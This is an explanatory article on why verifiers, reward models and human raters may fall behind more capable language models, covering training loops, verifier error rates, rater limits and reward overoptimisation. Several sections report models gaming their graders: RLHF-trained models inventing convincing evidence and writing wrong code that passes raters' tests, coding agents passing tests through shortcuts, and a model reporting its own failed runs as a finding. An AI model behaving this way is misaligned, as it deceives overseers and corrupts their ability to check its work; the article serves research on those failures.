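# Why external verifiers and reward models may fail to keep pace as language models grow more capable

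## How model outputs are checked during training, and the argument that checkers fall behind

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In post-training, it learns to give answers that people find correct and useful. Much of the material for post-training now comes from models, which write answers, programs and chains of reasoning that are then graded by a person, a second model or an ordinary computer program. Since at least 2018, researchers have worried that these graders become less reliable as the model they grade improves.

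Researchers call the model being trained the policy, or the generator. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores the policy's outputs. An external verifier is separate from the policy and is not trained as part of it.

### The training loop

A round of post-training starts with a batch of prompts. The model being trained generates several outputs for each prompt, and the verifier gives each output a score, often 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. Developers then use the scores to guide reinforcement learning or to choose training data.

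Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, weights each output by taking its score, subtracting the average score of all outputs for the same prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such uniform results are common even when the verifier is correct.

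The score that training uses, called the proxy reward, is a stand-in for the true reward, meaning the quality that the designers want. Most recipes for training on human preferences therefore include a brake. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × KL divergence

where KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small β leaves it freer to chase the score.

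The simplest way to choose training data by score is rejection sampling, which discards low-scoring outputs and trains the policy to imitate the rest. Best-of-n sampling keeps only the highest-scoring of n outputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead sampled four responses to each prompt, scored them, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest, discarding pairs with equal scores. A verifier's mistake lasts longer in selected data than in reinforcement learning, because a bad output in a dataset can be used to train any number of later models.

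### One bug, four verifiers

Suppose a billing program charges customers twice when a subscription renews on 29 February. The policy receives the code and the bug report and must write a patch. Developers train models on many tasks like this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how to make such tasks from real software projects. The team takes a change that programmers have merged and restores the code to its earlier, broken state.

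An engineer comparing two candidate patches can choose the better one, and may notice that one repairs the date arithmetic while the other only switches off billing on leap days. But people are too slow to rate all the new outputs that the policy produces at every step of training. The usual solution is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the model whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, its developers collected human comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, fitted a model to them, and used that model to score outputs during reinforcement learning.

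That fitted model is a reward model. It takes the bug report and one patch and returns a single number, with no explanation and without running any code.

A judge model is a language model instructed to assess outputs in words. It might read both patches, comment on the date arithmetic and then choose one patch. Under the prompt that Lambert reprints from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, the judge gives a short explanation and then chooses A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that both can bias a judge's verdict.

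To check a patch to billing software, an automatic test can run the patched program, set the date to 29 February, renew a subscription and count the charges. When the reward comes from such a program or from an answer key, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training practice, lists the advantages of using a program: the score is the same every time, arrives at once and costs almost nothing. However, the method only works for tasks that a program can check, and it is easy to write a careless check. A test that only checks that no customer is charged twice will pass a patch that switches billing off.

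Automated checks still depend on people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks sources of reward by how much continuing human effort they need. It puts a test suite written for one task on the same level as a human judgement of one answer, since each new task needs a new suite. Reward models and judge models are one level higher, meaning they need less continuing effort, because one set of human criteria can be used for many outputs.

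### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People generally do poorly when they have to hand a learning system numerical rewards directly, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observed. Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons instead. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a hidden strength and takes the probability that a judge prefers A to B to be A's share of their combined strength. With strengths written as e^a and e^b, where a and b are the scores of A and B, the formula is

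P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the reward model gives the arithmetic repair a score of 2 and the billing switch-off a score of 0, the formula predicts that raters will choose the repair 88 per cent of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the raters' actual choice. This penalty is 0.13 if they chose the repair and 2.13 if they chose the switch-off, so choices to which the model gave a low probability change the scores most. Developers build the reward model by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that turns its internal state into one number.

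The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 2 means nothing on its own. The reward model is trained to predict the raters' choice, which may not be the correct patch. If hurried engineers tend to pick the tidier-looking code, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will give higher scores to code that looks tidier.

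### True and false positives and negatives

A verifier that accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an incorrect output that it accepts, such as the one that switches off billing and passes the carelessly written test. A false negative is a correct output that it rejects, perhaps because the test requires a function name that wasn't in the bug report. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect outputs it rejects. The false positive rate is one minus the true negative rate.

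Gupta and Joshi summarize a verifier's performance with J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often has a J of 0. If the verifier's errors are random, they scale the learning signal by J.

The share of accepted outputs that are correct depends on the policy as well as on these rates. Suppose a test accepts 90 per cent of correct patches and 20 per cent of incorrect ones. If a weak policy writes 20 correct patches in 100, the test accepts 18 correct patches and 16 incorrect ones, so about 53 per cent of accepted patches are correct. If a stronger policy writes 80 correct patches in 100, the test accepts 72 correct patches and 4 incorrect ones, and the share rises to about 95 per cent. With fixed error rates, this share rises as the policy improves. Anyone who thinks that verifiers fall behind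 therefore has to explain why the error rates would worsen, or why the remaining errors would matter more.

### The argument

The explanation usually has three premises and a conclusion.

1. As policies grow stronger, their outputs become harder to evaluate.
2. A separately trained verifier reflects the older outputs in its training data and the limits of the people or models that taught it.
3. Training a policy against a verifier searches out the verifier's errors and rewards them.
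4. So, unless the verifier also improves, its scores carry less and less information about true quality as the policy improves.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of evaluation with answers, plans, proofs and code that people or weaker models may be unable to verify in full. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had already listed machine code, corporate networks and actions with delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. They also gave the other two premises, that a learned model usually gives meaningful predictions only on inputs like those it trained on, and that an agent learns to exploit a reward model that has stopped learning. In their example from Atari video games, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's scores for the agent rose while its real game score collapsed.

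Leike and colleagues nonetheless proposed reward modelling. Their proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, which counts against the first premise. They compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a route, but anyone can check one quickly. If evaluation is easier, a verifier can be much weaker than the policy and still be good enough. They allow for exceptions such as a bare yes-or-no answer, which is as hard to check as to produce, although asking for an explanation usually restores the advantage. The Qwen Team thinks that for coding agents, writing a sophisticated solution has now become easier than reliably verifying one.

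Yuan and colleagues raised two objections to the usual way of training with reward models. Reward models learn from human preferences, so the human level may cap them, and they stay frozen while the policy trains, so they cannot improve along with it. Yuan and colleagues instead let the policy score itself. The two objections are separable, because a reward model that receives new human comparisons every week is not frozen but still inherits the raters' limits. The cap depends on how well people can evaluate outputs, so if evaluating outputs is easier than producing them, the cap is above what people can produce.

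*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that a model "cannot climb above the discrimination ability of its judge", but its own simulation does not support an absolute limit. With a verifier whose scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, choosing the best of 4,096 outputs still gave 50.2 per cent of the gain from a perfect verifier, and under the formula that the simulation confirms, the gain keeps growing with more outputs. Such a verifier slows progress but does not cap it. Progress stops or reverses only if the model can find and repeat outputs that the verifier wrongly scores highly.

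### Three claims in one

"Verifiers fall behind" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The same verifier makes more mistakes on a stronger model's outputs, so its accuracy falls in absolute terms. Researchers can test this without any training by keeping the verifier fixed and changing the generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that a verifier's ability to catch wrong answers depends heavily on which model wrote them, and that stronger generators make fewer surface-level errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a verifier's true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger. Suppose this verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct outputs throughout, while the model being trained goes from 40 to 80 per cent correct. Filtering raises the share of correct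 outputs from 40 to 66 per cent at the start, but only from 80 to 82 per cent at the end. The accepted data are better by then, but the verifier contributes almost nothing to their quality.

A verifier may fall behind a stronger policy even if it remains as accurate as ever on the distinctions it was built to draw. Early in training, most patches for the billing bug crash, and any test can separate good patches from bad ones. Later, all eight attempts pass, and the difference that matters is whether a patch repairs the cause or only hides the symptom. The test gives both kinds of patch a 1, so GRPO gives every attempt a weight of zero. *The Verification Horizon* makes the general point that an evaluator calibrated on weak generators may fail to distinguish between high-quality outputs. Measuring the verifier's accuracy on the earlier kind of output would not reveal this problem.

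A verifier may be accurate on ordinary samples but fail once training optimises against it. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output, such as a keyword, that a policy can learn to produce. Verifiers can fail this way even when people can easily understand what is being checked, such as an Atari score. The literature looks most divided on this claim, since *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes post-training in its subtitle as "robust to erroneous rewards". Gupta and Joshi think most such conflicts can be resolved by asking whether the policy could exploit the errors. They add that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, so error rates during training are largely unknown.

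### Three requirements for a verifier

The Qwen Team's paper also sets out three requirements for verifiers. Scalability is whether a verifier can produce scores efficiently enough for training. Faithfulness is how fully the scores reflect what the user really wanted. Robustness is whether the scores stay faithful across varied and adversarial outputs, and as the policy trained on them keeps improving. A drop in absolute or relative accuracy is a loss of faithfulness, while a failure that appears only under optimisation is a loss of robustness. The team judges that most existing verifiers meet only two of these requirements, and its remarks suggest that reward models meet only one.

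| Verifier | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Poor | Good | Good |
| Reward model | Good | Partial: a fixed, simplified copy of varied wishes | Poor against a stronger policy |
| Judge model | Good | Good | Poor against a stronger policy |
| Automatic test | Good | Thin: covers a small part of what the user wanted | Fairly good |

The entries are rough, and some are open to dispute. The team's own experiments are evidence against rating tests as highly robust. On three coding benchmarks, an average of 28.57 per cent of one model's attempts passed the tests while using a shortcut that a separate monitor flagged. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* challenges the rating for human experts. It sets almost the same three conditions (a verifier should be sound, cheap and robust under optimisation) and lists human raters, along with reward models and judge models,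 among the verifiers that fail under enough optimisation pressure.

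## Human judgement of longer and more complex outputs

The Qwen Team rates human experts well, but this assumes that they understand the output and have time to read it. Developers often collect feedback from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each output, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for fitting a reward model to human choices and then training a policy against it.

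### How raters go wrong

A person rating patches for the leap-day billing bug can misjudge them for several unrelated reasons. An engineer who has never worked on subscriptions may not know when a yearly plan bought on 29 February should renew. An engineer who does know, but has forty patches to rate in a morning, may only check that the code looks sensible. A manager who sees complaints about double charges drop to zero, but doesn't see the code, can't tell whether the patch fixed the bug or stopped the system from charging customers at all. Any of them might also accept a bad patch because the note attached to it sounds confident.

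All of these mistakes appear in the data simply as approval of a bad patch. But more time would help the hurried colleague and do little for the engineer who lacks the knowledge.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separates problems that better practice could fix from those that would need a method other than RLHF. It classes raters' haste and inattention as fixable, though raters paid per item have a reason to cut corners and some hand the work to chatbots. It also classes missing information as fixable, and gives the example of a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using people's ratings of flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked to the raters like reaching for it.

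Casper and colleagues class two problems as fundamental. The first is that people judge some tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time. In one experiment they cite, raters with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The second is that people can be misled, and a reward model trained on their approval will then reward whatever misled them. The paper admits that the boundary between fundamental problems and others is not sharp. For example, a rater who has the whole record of an agent's work but only two minutes to read it is effectively missing information.

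### Difficulty and volume

Some outputs are too difficult for anyone available to judge. Experts could judge others, but there are far too few experts to review them all. Bad outputs get through in both cases, but the remedies are largely different.

If there are too many outputs to check, developers can hire more people, send only the doubtful cases to experts, or check a sample. A random sample of 400 outputs is enough to estimate an error rate of around 20 per cent to within about 4 percentage points, whether the full set holds ten thousand outputs or ten million. Checking a sample will show how far to trust the cheaper verifier that scored the rest, though it won't catch every bad output.

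Sampling doesn't help if the experts' verdicts are wrong, and adding raters may not help either. Suppose 101 people vote on whether an output is correct. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the output is misleading enough to cut each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Difficult outputs call for a way to improve each judgement, such as critiques or debates written by other models.

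### Training against hurried raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). For each question, it chose between two options and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem.

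The researchers trained small models of about 7 billion parameters. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule to imitate their raters, who in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

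People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers recruited on the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on test cases they wrote. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

Training hardly changed how often the models were correct. It changed the raters' verdicts a good deal.

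| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates before and after training are comparable because both cover only the problems that the model got wrong each time. Raters put as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs as the original's. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting.

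The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of a rater's three to five tests, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Its code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters had to rely on their tests. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

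Before any training, the readers' error rate was already about 42 per cent, not much better than chance. This is unsurprising, since a passage of that length takes most adults about a quarter of an hour to read. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the dataset's correct answers, so the questions were within human ability, but the raters didn't have enough time.

### The dispute over the training setup

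Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the study's code and found that the training program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. They also found that the reward models never received the passage at all. Under these conditions, a policy can't learn to answer correctly and its reward model can't assess whether it has, so the policy can learn little except how to sound right.

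They then reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50 per cent in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passage for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

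In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters struggled to read. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the programming result. It also includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that popular training software commonly cuts text short, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

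The reply is a reasonable defence of studying the setup, but a weaker defence of calling it standard practice, as the 2024 paper did. The critique does not undermine the human measurements. People who were given the passage and paid to be right approved more wrong answers after the models were trained. But the study no longer shows that ordinary RLHF produces models like this, or how large the effect would be if it did. It also provides little evidence about stronger models, because training did not change the models' size and hardly improved their accuracy. The study is evidence that optimisation can exploit a verifier, in this case a person working under time pressure.

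### More code than reviewers can read

The best evidence on the volume of output comes from workplace programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly.

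Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

On those figures, the number of changes that drew a human comment still grew by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so careful reading per person held steady while the amount of code multiplied. The number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

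Steady reverts are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that people still judge code well, because they don't revert code over faults they haven't noticed. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

When people did review AI-written code, they don't seem to have simply approved it. Within the company, AI-written code took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other code by the same author, and drew about 9 per cent more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review on AI-generated code, although He and colleagues found no extra rounds.

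Human review has also declined in open-source AI projects, though less evenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI had a formal human review, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation ("fleet operators"), the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

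*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. In its survey, 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews suggested that the teams turning to AI were the overloaded ones.

### Experts grading frontier models

With enough time and the right knowledge, people can still find faults in the strongest models' work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. In the October 2026 round, the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

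Some of the faults were easy to miss. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed that finding.

The next round covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

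These conditions favoured the human graders, though. They knew the work, had a list of requirements, and had a manageable number of outputs to grade, most of them worse than their own work. The results also leave out any faults the graders overlooked. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so its tests lean towards work that models still do badly.

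### How far experts agree

Even experts with plenty of time notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, one human reviewer made only 25.8 per cent of the points that another had made about the same paper.

If reviewers worked independently and every problem were equally easy to spot, that overlap would mean each reviewer finds about a quarter of the problems and three together find about 59 per cent. Some real problems are easier to spot than others, and reviewers tend to find the same obvious ones, so the true coverage may well be lower. Some of the points reviewers raise are also matters of taste. Still, one expert's lack of objection to part of a complex piece of work is weak evidence that the part is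 sound.

The students in Wen's programming study judged something with a definite answer, but their ratings still had a correlation of only 0.63 with one another. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement on a task that seems routine. They trained assistants for three weeks to record whether papers reported basic facts about their human evaluations. On yes-or-no questions, the assistants agreed with the lead researchers 81 per cent of the time. After correcting for chance, that is about half of the possible agreement.

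Only around half of the papers that used people to evaluate long texts included the instructions given to raters, and readers often can't tell whether a "human-verified" label came from an expert or from a student working quickly. Human evaluation is also becoming less common in this research as judge models spread.

### AI reviews against expert reviews

Reviewing research papers is among the most demanding kinds of evaluation, and *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that models now do it better than specialists. The study compared 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers, from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts, with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same drafts. The AI reviews were rated higher on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The main judge was another model, GPT-5.5,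 and former journal editors judged a sample. To check whether GPT-5.5 favoured the AI's writing style, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in that style.

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) objects to using either models or editors as judges. Li argues that models may favour each other's output because they work in similar ways, and that the editors couldn't assess scientific depth because they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. Li cites another study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, but concedes that authors may prefer whichever review requires less work from them. Li adds that no study has tested AI reviews under normal conditions, where authors must answer every point.

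Li's objection about the editors seems the stronger one. King and Worthington tested for a bias towards AI style, but rewriting can't give judges knowledge of a paper they haven't studied. A judge has to redo much of the reviewer's work to tell whether a criticism is deep or only sounds deep.

Li goes too far in answering that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of nearly 23,000 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but thought them too long and poor at telling important problems from minor ones.

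*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews cover more of the concerns people raise than a single human reviewer does, but that this advantage largely disappears after adjusting for length. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. King and Worthington used a different model and panel of judges, so the two results on accuracy may not conflict.

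### Which tasks show a decline

Human review has declined most clearly in coverage, because models now produce work such as code faster than people can read it. Reviewers lack time, and a company can decide which changes still need a human reader. Reviewers' accuracy has also fallen when they judge persuasive answers under time limits, at least when training selects for persuasion. The setup behind this finding was faulty, so the likely size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

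Epoch's results show no such decline for specialists grading work in their own field with clear criteria and enough time. The evidence from peer review is harder to interpret. Expert reviewers miss a lot, but King and Worthington cite studies from 2010 and 2012 that found low agreement between reviewers long before language models wrote papers. If an AI reviewer outperforms an expert, this may be because experts have always missed many problems, not because they have become worse at reviewing.

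To show that difficulty itself is making human judgement worse, a study would need to have the same experts, given the same time, judge successively stronger models on problems with known answers. Wen and colleagues used problems with known answers but did not test a stronger model. Epoch did have stronger models, but it lacked an independent record of the faults its graders missed.

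## Reward models under optimisation pressure

The Atari example that Leike and colleagues gave comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. They fitted a reward model to comparisons between pairs of clips under two seconds long. In most runs, a program with access to the real score picked the better clip. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, most of them collected while the agent trained, so the reward model's data continued to cover the agent's latest behaviour. By the end of training, the reward model's predictions tracked the real score reasonably well in most games.

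When Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them, the real score collapsed in three games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. The researchers saw agents persistently exploit the reward model only when they froze it. A later section discusses how fresh comparisons could correct such errors.

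The frozen models had been fitted adequately to the first agent's behaviour, but the second agent did not have to behave the same way.

### Accuracy on old outputs

Developers usually assess a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. During policy training, however, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when those outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's.

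Answer length is a simple example. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that, and every answer in the comparison data has between 50 and 300 words. A reward model that gives a point for each extra word will rank held-out answers from the same data well. Reinforcement learning will then push the policy towards 1,000-word answers, which the reward model scores higher than any answer in the data.

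More comparisons of the same kind would not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimisation as a distribution shift combined with a reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly. Training finds the best approximation to the true reward on the starting policy's outputs. Once the policy has moved, a different approximation would be best, and even unlimited data from the starting policy would not produce it. In the length example, the straight line that best fits short answers fits long ones very badly.

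Held-out accuracy is a rather poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judge models to supply preferences for training story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that gave only a verdict trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2 to 82.3 per cent, but the judge became less useful.

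"Better" here means rated higher by a 32-billion-parameter model fitted to Reddit votes, which also gave verdicts without reasoning. When another model compared some of the outputs, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show which side was better. The reversal may have occurred partly because the judges resembled the model that graded the results.

### Selection favours overestimates

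A reward model's scores can also be misleading on outputs just like those it was fitted on, because training keeps the outputs with the highest scores, and these include outputs the model overrated as well as good ones.

Suppose the quality of candidate patches for the leap-day billing bug follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. Across all patches, the errors average zero. But if the developers draw 1,000 patches and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 on average, with about 2.3 coming from true quality and 2.3 from error.

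The general formula, when quality and error are both bell-shaped and average zero, is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. A noisier reward model gives a smaller fraction, but the fraction is always positive. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that selection among bell-shaped quantities can reproduce this shortfall but cannot make true quality fall. Selecting for noise therefore explains why a reward model promises too much. It does not explain the collapse in the Atari games.

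### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurement of overoptimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge true quality at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the output it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

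They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of the paper's examples uses a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, the highest-scoring answer was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which both models scored highly. Scores on single questions fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

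To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, which give KL in units called nats. At n = 1,000 it is about 5.9 nats, and at n = 60,000 about 10. The gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average, then follows two simple formulas:

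- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it then bends down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold at the start, where its slope is infinite.

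### Where the peaks are

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b)

The gold score returns to its starting level at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1), where R = b e^(a/b − 1)

This curve returns to the starting level at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

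With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, R peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), or about 1,400 samples. Halving b doubles both d and R at the peak. Reaching the peak would then take about 200 billion samples, so nobody doing best-of-n sampling with a good enough reward model would ever see the decline.

Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, R peaks at 1.36, 7.4 nats from the start. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises R to 1.79. Larger reward models had this kind of effect in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, where b fell smoothly as reward model size increased and the same a could be used for every size.

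KL distances are not comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, and some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold score. A KL penalty, the usual way to limit overoptimisation, had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

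The experiment's biggest weakness is its gold model, a neural network built in the same way as the proxies. The gold model and the proxies may therefore share errors that the experiment cannot detect. The gold model also leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want, which was the problem with the hurried readers in Wen's study.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* measures true reward by running programs and checking their output, rather than using a learned gold model. In its smallest test, a simple learned verifier looked only at which operations a short program contained and in what order. The true reward of the programs it chose peaked near n = 512 and had fallen almost to its starting level by n = 2,048. In a richer set of about 10 billion possible programs, true reward levelled off without falling. Under GRPO, a frozen reward model's scores rose while true reward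 fell by 90 per cent. The decline is therefore real, at least in these small experiments, but it does not always occur.

### Why the true reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use an existing classification of Goodhart effects to interpret their curves.

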